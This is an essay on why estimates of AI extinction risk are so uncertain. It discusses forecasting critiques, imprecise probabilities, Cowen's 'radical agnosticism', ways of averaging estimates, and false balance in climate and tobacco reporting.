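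*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows that even abundant data can be of little help in estimating extinction risk. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously, because the pattern holds over a roughly thousandfold range of death tolls and the calculation extends it by a further factor of about ten million. If the trend curved slightly downward, the answer would be a thousand times smaller.

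People also have trouble estimating small probabilities because they have no lower bound to work from. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it lies between about ten thousand and a billion, but a probability can be arbitrarily small, and one in a million and one in a trillion can feel much alike. The wording of a question can therefore change the answer greatly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, the median reply was 2%. In a follow-up survey, its researchers mentioned some unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Experts may be more consistent than these members of the public, but at least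 one answer in each pair must be very wrong.

Breaking the question into steps can add errors. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how the stages were connected, since a candidate who survives one has shown some of the strength needed for the next. If the first stage had been a coin toss and each survivor then had an 80% chance at every later stage, Trump's chance would have been 16%. Many estimates of AI risk also multiply a chain of conditional probabilities.

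titotal's most awkward point for the defender of "nobody knows" is what he calls humility bias. He imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a major eruption within 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to claim 99% confidence in anything, so he says 5%. The best scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. A person can be ignorant of the exact chance of an event and still be entitled to call it tiny.

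These arguments make a strong case against trusting any particular estimate of extinction risk to within a factor of ten, but they give much less support to a noncommittal answer about whether AI will soon transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the 2024 essay that people can usefully forecast benchmark scores and economic effects, because such events are neither unique nor rare. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of 96% for "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but objected that the question defined parity by exam results and so had little to do with real work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) republished the essay with a new preface as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They write there that today's extinction estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024, but that in general "being quantitative about forecasts is good".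 Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its regular survey of AI experts.

### What a bare number does to its listeners

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated in writing that there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that the figure sounds scientific, as if Hubinger knew something his readers didn't, and so lends authority to what she considers a wild claim. Harford (2026) is equally critical in *The problem with P(doom)*, whose title uses the industry's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the question is too tangled to think through, he asks sarcastically, why not make up a number?

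Shendruk's article also shows how easily people can drop the conditions attached to a number. She quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but then restates it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. This shortens the period from ten years to about four, which makes the 10% risk much more alarming.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar loss in government. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. The 2026 preface adds that the two don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead anyone.

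A single number can also hide why a person is uncertain. Suppose someone finds two theories equally plausible, one putting the chance of extinction at one in a million and the other at 10%. Their overall probability is about 5%. That is the correct figure for a bet, but it sounds like a settled view that the risk is moderate, which neither theory implies.

Defenders of forecasting reply that words are no better than numbers. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, once asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "probably" and "little chance", and they disagreed widely about many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but "negligible" is as open to interpretation as the "may" in a headline. If unsupported numbers mislead, unsupported adjectives probably do too, and they are harder to correct.

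They add that people already reason about events with few precedents. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, yet governments still have to consider how a particular move would change the chance of their use. Asking for probabilities makes analysts work through those conditional questions. Asking repeatedly also shows which way opinion is moving. In December 2021 Metaculus users began forecasting whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They put the probability at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspapers meanwhile published confident articles on both sides. The war is a much easier case than AI extinction, because forecasters could watch troops gather, but it had no obvious reference class either.

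People who give numbers also commit themselves to changing their minds by a definite amount. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. Another puts extinction at 10% and the attack at 80%. If the attack happens, Bayes' rule lets the first person's estimate of extinction rise at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, and the second person's rise to at most 12.5%. The attack would surprise the first person far more than the second, but they would be unlikely to discover this difference if they had only told each other "unlikely" and "worrying".

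These replies show that numbers help people who examine the reasoning behind them. They answer Shendruk's complaint less well, because it concerns the millions of people who see one figure in a headline. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that forecasters publish the process and evidence behind each forecast, which fits both points. Hubinger could then have kept the number in his post, but he would have needed to add a paragraph of reasons.

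### The forecast inside the critics' policy advice

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond saying that nobody knows and advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development. They call such restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. That claim compares the probability of extinction with and without restrictions. People can know the direction of a change without knowing its size, as doctors knew that smoking was harmful before they could measure how harmful. But they need some trustworthy account of how the harm comes about, and Narayanan and Kapoor have just argued that nobody has one for AI extinction. Readers made this objection in the comments under the essay.

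The two have also hinted at the range they have in mind. They remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimist, which puts that figure at roughly 1 in 7,000. They don't offer it as an estimate, but the remark suggests they have some view of the risk.

Their later work makes plain forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. They call this the median outcome and say they haven't tried to attach probabilities. In slides with the same title on the World Bank's website, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list among their most important pieces one from June 2026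 on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, "and won't".

This prediction rests on a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge assuming that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns of adoption to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that they jump from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI continues the history of earlier technologies, but adds that their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that electrification is a closer precedent for the adoption of AI in factories and offices than any past event is for extinction. But if AI follows electricity's path, extinction is very unlikely, so a precedent for adoption also implies a rough answer about extinction.

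Their policy advice partly follows Lempert's method. They look for measures that do some good, or at least no harm, even if their assumptions prove wrong, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and reports of AI accidents. Supporting these doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction. They also cautiously recommend measures, including the open release of AI models, that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A policy that helps in one future and harms in another isn't robust across both, so recommending it, even for now, means giving more weight to the first future.

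They do have a defence that doesn't rely on a forecast. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must prove their case. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, they use this principle to explain why they examine only the reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk. But the principle isn't enough on its own. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that precaution is sometimes justified and ask for a stronger justification when governments act before any harm has occurred. How strong that justification should be depends partly on how likely and how bad the harm is.

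In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast that limits on access to powerful models would gain at most a few months, because rivals and freely downloadable models catch up so quickly, and they argue that governments should put the effort into defences instead. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, traces the dispute to disagreement about the speed of progress. The group expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years and to become far more capable as a result. If they are right, a few months could matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devote a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027* is hard to find.

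By autumn 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were blunter, suggesting in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) that warnings of extinction may be "sincere but simply wrong". They accept calculations of expected harm for pandemics, citing a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate preparation at a dollar or two per person per year in most countries, but reject them for AI extinction. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* has a similar pattern. Its two writers, who claim no special expertise in AI, distrust seemingly precise claims about catastrophe, then call extinction scenarios far-fetched and treat AI-assisted weapons as a real danger.

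The critics may still be right about numbers. But someone who cites their objection in support of "nobody knows" leaves out their view that extinction by AI is too improbable to drive policy.

### Answering with a range

The last step of the argument moves from "no precise number" to "no number". James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends a position between the two, most fully in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). A credence is a degree of belief. Joyce imagines an urn of coins, each black on one side and grey on the other. The factory that made them can give a coin any bias, and nobody knows which biases are common in the urn. He asks how confident someone should be that a coin drawn from it will land black.

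Someone who gives the natural-seeming answer of 50% because they assume every bias is equally common has to be almost certain that, if they drew 1,000 coins from the urn and tossed each once, about half would land black. Nothing they know about the urn supports that. Joyce thinks their state of mind should match their evidence, so it should consist of many probabilities at once.

An imprecise probability is a set $C$ of probability functions, each of which is a complete and consistent assignment of probabilities. A person's probability for a claim $X$ is the range of values $c(X)$ for $c$ in $C$. They are definitely more confident in $X$ than in $Y$ if $c(X) > c(Y)$ for every $c$ in $C$. Joyce compares the set to a committee. The person holds the opinions that all its members share and has no settled opinion where they differ.

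Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that rational people can't have beliefs like this. He describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Most people would have no idea what probability to give to toothpaste coming next. Elga maintains that they should still have one, and he supports this with two bets on some claim H, offered one straight after the other:

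| | H is true | H is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | Lose 10 dollars | Win 15 dollars |
| Bet B | Win 15 dollars | Lose 10 dollars |
| Both bets | Win 5 dollars | Win 5 dollars |

Anyone who takes both bets gains 5 dollars for certain, so it seems irrational to turn both down. If someone gives H the probability $p$, bet A is worth $15 - 25p$ dollars on average and bet B is worth $25p - 10$ dollars. Bet A is attractive when $p$ is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%, so anyone who gives H a single probability will want at least one of them.

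Now suppose H is "AI will do most AI research by 2030", and someone's probability for H is the range from 30% to 70%. The expected value of each bet then ranges from minus 2.50 dollars to 7.50 dollars across the committee. Some members would refuse A, and others would refuse B. If a choice is reasonable whenever at least one member supports it, the person may turn down A, then turn down B, and pass up a sure 5 dollars.

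The obvious repair is a rule that anyone who refuses A must accept B. Elga replies that the right decision about B would then depend on the past in a way that is hard to justify. Two people could have the same beliefs about H, the same money and the same offer of B, and one would have to accept it merely because they had just refused A.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answer Elga in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014). They argue that he assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. One way is to compare whole plans. Every member of the committee ranks "take both bets" above "refuse both", since 5 dollars is more than nothing, so the person can rule out refusing both without a fixed opinion about either bet alone. They then have to remember their plan when the second offer comes. People already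 do that when they save for a house or finish a course of antibiotics, so it seems a smaller burden than inventing a precise probability. Philosophers still disagree about whether Elga's challenge succeeds.

Neither side of the dispute gives much support to a noncommittal answer. If Elga is right, a rational person has a single probability even in the toothpaste and jellyfish case, and anyone who says "I have no probability" is admitting to a fault in their reasoning. If Joyce is right, a range of probabilities can accurately report what someone believes, but the range must still have endpoints, and it matters where they are.

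Katja Grace describes AI experts as disputing whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 20%. Someone who adopts 1% to 20% as their own range leaves most of the question open, since the top is twenty times the bottom, but they still reject Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament, and the public's 1 in 30 million. If offered Elga's two bets on a claim with that range, they would take bet A and refuse bet B without hesitation, because on average A is worth at least 10 dollars and B loses at least 5.

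They can also learn from evidence. A warning sign that would raise a 10% estimate to about 18% moves the ends of this range to about 2% and 33%. A range from 0% to 100% doesn't move at all, because for every probability between those ends there is a lower one that the evidence would raise to that level. A person who literally had no idea would be just as ignorant after any amount of evidence short of proof.

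A range can guide decisions too. If the risk is at least 1%, a measure that removes a tenth of it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.1 percentage points. Gowers (2026) estimates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that a reduction of that size would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers, a mathematician, had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried to be and thinks the stakes justify finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of multiplication, and they have a point, because nobody knows whether a given measure would cut the risk by a tenth, leave it unchanged, or increase it. But someone who accepted 1% as a minimum couldn't dismiss the subject as too speculative to study.

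A sceptic can still ask where the 1% and the 20% come from, since evidence too weak to support a point estimate may also be too weak to support the ends of a range. This objection has force, and the ends will be imprecise. But someone unsure whether the lower end is 1% or 0.1% can say so and widen the range. titotal, who thinks extinction estimates confuse more than they inform, does something similar with the chance that someone maliciously steers an asteroid into the Earth. He gives no point estimate but is willing to put the chance below 1 in 10,000, because hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, the project would need many collaborators, and the Earth is a small target.

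## Why uncertainty does not make outcomes equally likely

People who admit that nobody knows what AI will do still have to rely on some expectation when they make decisions. Some treat the possible outcomes as equally likely, while others act as though nothing unusual will happen. Both expectations are claims about probability, and not knowing what will happen does not by itself justify either one.

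### "Nobody knows, so take the plunge"

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen makes a well-known argument for going ahead with AI despite uncertainty. He argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely, and he concludes that "we should take the plunge".

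Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, nobody would be reassured by being unable to predict what would happen next.

Alexander suggests that Cowen's argument might work if he means that events almost never wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence we should stay close to that low base rate. But he replies that the rate depends on the comparison. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. He also counts about a dozen times when a species of human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, which suggests 100%. The second comparison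 is shakier, because anthropologists still argue about why the older species vanished. But the first doesn't justify a risk of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of trials. After a hundred inventions without such a disaster, the next one has an estimated risk of 1/102, or about 1%.

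Or Cowen might mean that we should ignore a danger until somebody demonstrates it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this rule by arguing that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. Alexander compares the rule with what doctors did in early 2020, when they found no study on whether the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did. They had no evidence that it didn't, either. In a later Bloomberg column, reprinted in the Bangkok Post (2023), Cowen complained that AI pessimists lack the large body of peer-reviewed research that supports warnings about climate change. The lack of research is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of doom, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

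### Cowen's argument in its best form

Alexander leaves out the passage in which Cowen best answers him. Cowen imagines readers asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He replies that nobody can stay on the ground. Americans have lived through decades of military dominance and slow technological change, and he thinks that calm is ending anyway. He concludes that they must choose between two uncertain futures, and that the one with AI at least offers better science and some protection against other dangers.

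He also gives a reason to distrust fears that grow the longer people talk. It is easier to describe how a society could collapse than how it would hold together, so a long discussion tends to make everyone more pessimistic. His argument might then run as follows:

1. Stories of catastrophe are easier to invent than stories of success, so their number and vividness are poor evidence.
2. A future without advanced AI would be radically uncertain too.
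3. If nobody can tell which future is more dangerous, we should choose the one with more knowledge and growth, which have usually served people well.

The first step is a sound warning, but it doesn't establish how much to discount the stories. The third step doesn't follow from the second. Someone choosing between taking an untested drug and leaving an illness untreated is unsure about both outcomes but may still have good reason to think one is worse. Cowen also relies on forecasts that a radical agnostic should hesitate to make. He writes that international cooperation isn't a real option, and when a friend later asked what could stop or greatly slow AI, he answered "Not much" in The Free Press. He may well be right, but that would mean some predictions about AI are possible.

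People can also choose something between stopping and plunging ahead. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner rejects both and proposes a crash programme of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. His model is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's effort to speed up Covid vaccines. Cowen is closer to this position than his slogan suggests, because he supports alignment research and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

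Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, shares Cowen's enthusiasm for most new technology but thinks machines smarter than people are different. He says his fear doesn't depend on a detailed story. If people build something that is smarter and much faster than they are and can copy itself, he expects it to take control of the future by one route or another. Similarly, a person who saw the first fires could not have predicted steam engines but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals. Mowshowitz would spend the time before the plane takes off making it safer, even if everyone had to board eventually.

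Cowen's agnosticism overlooks that an outcome can be likely even if each specific route to it is unlikely. A patient whose immune system has failed is in great danger, even if a doctor cannot say which infection will kill them and each possible infection is unlikely. Extinction and a prosperous future could each come about in many ways, so neither is improbable just because each of its specific scenarios is.

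Mowshowitz makes a similar mistake in the opposite direction when he argues that real agnosticism should make us pessimistic. He says that most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, would contain little that people value. But treating all those possibilities as equally likely is a large assumption, since engineers don't pick AI systems at random from every possible mind. His argument about intelligence and control is stronger, and it depends on evidence about AI.

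Cowen has often been less agnostic elsewhere. In an interview given before the release of GPT-4 and excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world, because a language model doesn't think and can't act on the physical world in the necessary way. In the Bangkok Post column, he calls AI no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war, and more likely to lower the total risk than to raise it, though he adds that nobody has a scientific way of measuring this. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) predict an age of unprecedented flourishing, along with a crisis about what it is to be a person.

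Cowen's recent forecasts are still more specific. A keynote description in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports his view that "human bottlenecks" will limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. He expects AI to change jobs radically without causing mass unemployment. Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026) reports that he sees adjustment as the main difficulty. These are ordinary forecasts that he gives reasons for, and growth of 4% or 5% would count against his growth forecast. They are also the kind of medium-term prediction about a radical technology that he said in 2023 no one was good at making.

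### Dividing up the possibilities

The principle of indifference, named by Keynes, is the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for a fair die because the six faces are alike, which is evidence about how the die will land. The future of AI doesn't come divided into similar outcomes, so forecasters have to decide what counts as one possibility.

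How the possible outcomes are divided up can determine the answer. The table shows three ways to divide the possible dates by which AI does most AI research, with equal probabilities within each row.

| Possibilities | Chance of "before 2030" |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2030; not before 2030 | 50% |
| Before 2030; the 2030s; the 2040s; later or never | 25% |
| By the end of 2027; in 2028; in 2029; later or never | 75% |

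Treating outcomes as equally likely gives different probabilities depending on how the outcomes are divided, even when the event and the evidence are the same. A finer scale doesn't solve this problem. Suppose someone knows only that the event will come between one and 100 years from now. That information is compatible with two different estimates of the chance that it comes within five years. If every year is equally likely, the chance is about 4%. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that one to two years has the same chance as 50 to 100, the chance is about 35%.

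The same trick can make extinction look improbable. Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that Cowen may be reasoning that death is only one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance. For the starship, Alexander lists friendly traders, missionaries, curious scientists and an empty hull, and points out that inventing more scenarios can push the chance of death below 0.5%. An alarmist could raise the chance by listing death by plague, heat and accident as separate outcomes. Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant suggests this reading, though he may have meant only that no single story deserves much confidence.

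Alexander's own rule has a problem too. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. Keynes had already described the problem using a book whose colour we don't know. If "the book is red", "the book is black" and "the book is blue" each get 50%, the total is 150%. The rule can only work for a statement whose alternatives we know nothing about.

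This does little to weaken Alexander's case against Cowen, because he uses the rule to show that ignorance alone can't justify a low probability. Anyone who calls extinction unlikely must be relying on something they know or assume. Alexander's own estimate is 33%, and he asks whether Cowen's "distant possibility" means 33%, 5% or 1%.

More uncertainty should make confident people on both sides less confident. If the evidence is as thin as Cowen believes, that weakens the case for both Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate of catastrophe and a flat denial of the risk. How far each side should move depends on the remaining evidence, and there is no particular reason to stop at 50%. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score badly on those where the evidence points one way.

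### Two ways to average

Some people are unsure because they trust more than one model of the future. Suppose someone trusts two models equally, and one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%. They could use the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, or they could multiply the two and take the square root, which gives the geometric mean:

$$\frac{0.10+0.001}{2}=0.0505 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{0.10\times 0.001}=0.01$$

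If one model puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is exactly 1%. The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the models is true and each is equally likely to be the true one. In 2,000 situations like this, 1,000 would follow the first model and produce 100 catastrophes, and the other 1,000 would produce one, for a total of 101 in 2,000, or 5.05%.

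The geometric mean is useful instead when both numbers are rough measurements of the same quantity and each could be off by some multiple. If one scale is likely to read ten times too high and the other ten times too low, the true weight is probably near the geometric mean. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues found that taking the geometric mean of the odds, rather than of the probabilities, often works well for combining forecasts from many people.

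The arithmetic and geometric means each have a weakness as ways of combining probability estimates. If one model gives 10% and another gives one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, so the highest estimate largely determines the result. The geometric mean of the same two estimates is about one in three million, and it falls to zero if the second estimate is zero, so one overconfident optimist can override everyone else.

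Alex Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the treatment of uncertainty can affect an estimate. It starts from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps. Bates used the spread of people's answers for each step, rather than a single number, and simulated many combinations. His best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%. Most combinations gave a low risk, and a few gave a very high one.

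Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. The risk of catastrophe is 73% in one of the eight possible combinations, about 8% in three, and below 1% in the other four. The geometric mean of these risks is 2.7%, but the arithmetic mean is 12.5%.

Critics replied that Bates's low figure comes from choosing a geometric average. Each step in the three-step chain has an average chance of 50%, so if the steps vary independently, the arithmetic mean for the whole chain is 12.5%. Uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower that mean, but it does concentrate most of the risk in a few possible worlds.

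Bates borrowed his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord (2018) asked why we see no aliens. They showed that if we are very unsure about each step towards intelligent life, the galaxy may well be empty even if the average estimate of the number of civilisations is high. The number of civilisations can really be zero, but Bates was estimating a probability, and someone who is unsure of a probability has to average over its possible values before betting on the event.

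Bates can reply that his spread came from different people's answers, and geometric averages suit pooled opinions. But he also treated the spread as a description of what the world might be like, which favours the critics' method. His observation that the risk may be concentrated in a few dangerous worlds holds under either method, and it gives researchers a reason to find out which kind of world this is.

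### Low probabilities and high stakes

Someone can expect a plane to land safely and still refuse to board because it has a 2% chance of crashing. The belief and the decision are consistent, because the losses are so unequal. If a disaster has probability *p* and would cost *L*, a precaution that removes a share *r* of the risk is worth its cost *C* on average when

$$p \times r \times L > C.$$

"It probably won't happen" therefore describes how likely an outcome is, but doesn't settle whether to act. Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive AI but still favours obstructing its development.

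A person can also worry about AI without accepting any estimate of the odds of extinction. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* calls the extinction odds that AI staff give each other "bullshitting and spitballing". But it also cautions left-leaning critics against brushing off the warnings, because developers are rapidly advancing a technology that often does things they didn't intend.

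Cowen suspects that the worriers don't believe their own estimates. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he tells them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if prices fall far enough. He argues that most catastrophes would alarm investors well before killing everyone, so the options' owners would have time to cash in. He takes the worriers' failure to buy as a sign that, deep down, they think "it really won't be that bad after all".

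Tom Chivers, the writer Cowen was answering, expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against the market foolish. He also sees a risk that AI kills everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

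The puts are also a poor bet for someone who fears only extinction. Suppose they see a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and think that in half of those cases the market would crash early enough for them to cash in. Buying $5,000 of puts a year would cost them $50,000 for a 5% chance of a payout, and only the puts for the year of the crash would pay off. To break even on average, that year's $5,000 would have to return $1 million, and the owner would have little time to spend it. Cowen's advice makes more sense for someone who expects an AI disaster that most people survive.

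In his Bloomberg column, Cowen also pointed out that the risk of doom doesn't show up in market prices. That is weak evidence about extinction, because no trader could collect on it. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* adds that even insurers struggle to price less extreme threats from AI, because they have too little evidence. One body that writes standard policies has issued a template that excludes damage by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Insurers have money at stake, and they don't assume that a risk they can't measure is small.

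### Would this justify any alarm?

Cowen has a more serious objection to the appeal to stakes. In the Bangkok Post column, he describes how worriers ask for your probability of doom, note that it can't be zero, and then ask whether any chance of total extinction calls for great caution. The same argument would justify great caution about almost any frightening story. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in a 2007 blog post. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fabulous reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Governments that give in too easily face a similar problem, since a country that spent 1% of its income on each of a hundred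 alarms would have nothing left.

One reply is that a 1% or 10% risk is far greater than the tiny odds in Pascal's mugging. Airlines and homeowners pay to avoid dangers much less likely than 1%. But this reply assumes that the evidence supports a figure of at least 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has such evidence.

A better reply is that a wild story usually has an equally wild opposite. Perhaps the mugger will punish people who pay him. If neither story has more support, they cancel out. A warning therefore deserves attention only when the reasons for it are better than those for its opposite.

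Cowen says AI will probably lower total risk by improving science. Suppose all other dangers add up to a 5% chance of extinction this century, and advanced AI would halve that. AI would then lower the total only if its own risk were below about 2.6%. If the other dangers add up to 0.1%, AI's own risk would have to be below about 0.05%. Cowen may be right, but his claim depends on estimates of these risks, and he thinks people can't make that kind of estimate.

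A chance of catastrophe too small to justify halting AI could still justify paying for research to make it safer. Cowen declines to name a probability, but he treats the risk as large enough to spend some of his grant programme's money on alignment research.

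## False balance in journalism

"Experts disagree" is a claim about the present, so people can check it now, unlike a forecast for 2050. Reporters made the same claim about smoking, vaccines and climate change long before they made it about AI. Researchers have studied how much experts really disagreed on those subjects, what newspapers printed and what readers believed afterwards.

### How balance misleads

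The idea that reporters should be objective is fairly recent. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) traces it to news agencies of the mid-to-late nineteenth century, which sold bare facts that newspapers could comment on. British and American newsrooms made balance routine during the first half of the twentieth century. The political communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1989 that balance requires reporters to present the legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides in any significant dispute and to give them "roughly equal attention".

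Balance suits an election campaign, where voters have to choose between candidates and a reporter should not choose for them. It also saves time, because a reporter on a deadline can rarely check a chemist's claims but can usually phone somebody who rejects them. In 1992 Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, who study science journalism, called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". Quoting both sides also protects reporters from accusations of bias.

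Quoting one expert from each side misleads readers when nearly all the experts agree. Suppose 97% of the specialists in a field accept a claim and 3% reject it. Two specialists picked at random would disagree about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), but a reporter who always looks for one from each side will find a disagreement every time. The article would be much the same if the field were evenly split, so readers can't tell from it how much the specialists agree.

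Interest groups can turn a settled matter into a two-sided story with only a few credentialed people who will dissent whenever a reporter calls. This helps them most when the evidence against them is strongest, because reporters covering a truly divided field would find dissenters on their own.

After researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies founded a research committee in 1954 and told the public that scientists hadn't settled the question. In a 1969 document, one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, wrote, "Doubt is our product." *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the industry pressed journalists to give its side equal attention.

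*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) describes a similar plan that opponents of climate policy later drafted. People from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups wrote it at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington, and it was leaked in 1998. They wanted to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on influencing journalists. They would judge their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. The leaked draft doesn't show how much of the plan they carried out.

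### Climate change in US newspapers

Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff counted something very close to what the industry group had planned to count. They searched four leading newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post) for news articles that mentioned "global warming" between 1988 and 2002. They found 3,543, leaving out opinion pieces, and read a sample of 636. In pilot tests the two researchers classified articles the same way 93% of the time. They asked how each relevant article treated two questions, and the percentages they published correspond to these numbers of articles:

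| Question | How the article treated it | Articles | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are people contributing to global warming? | Only the argument that they are | 20 | 5.9% |
| | Both sides, with emphasis on the human contribution | 120 | 35.3% |
| | Roughly equal attention to both sides | 179 | 52.6% |
| | Both sides, with emphasis on doubt | 21 | 6.2% |
| What should governments do about it? | Mainly immediate or mandatory action | 39 | 10.6% |
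| | Roughly equal attention to both approaches | 287 | 78.2% |
| | Mainly cautious or voluntary action | 41 | 11.2% |

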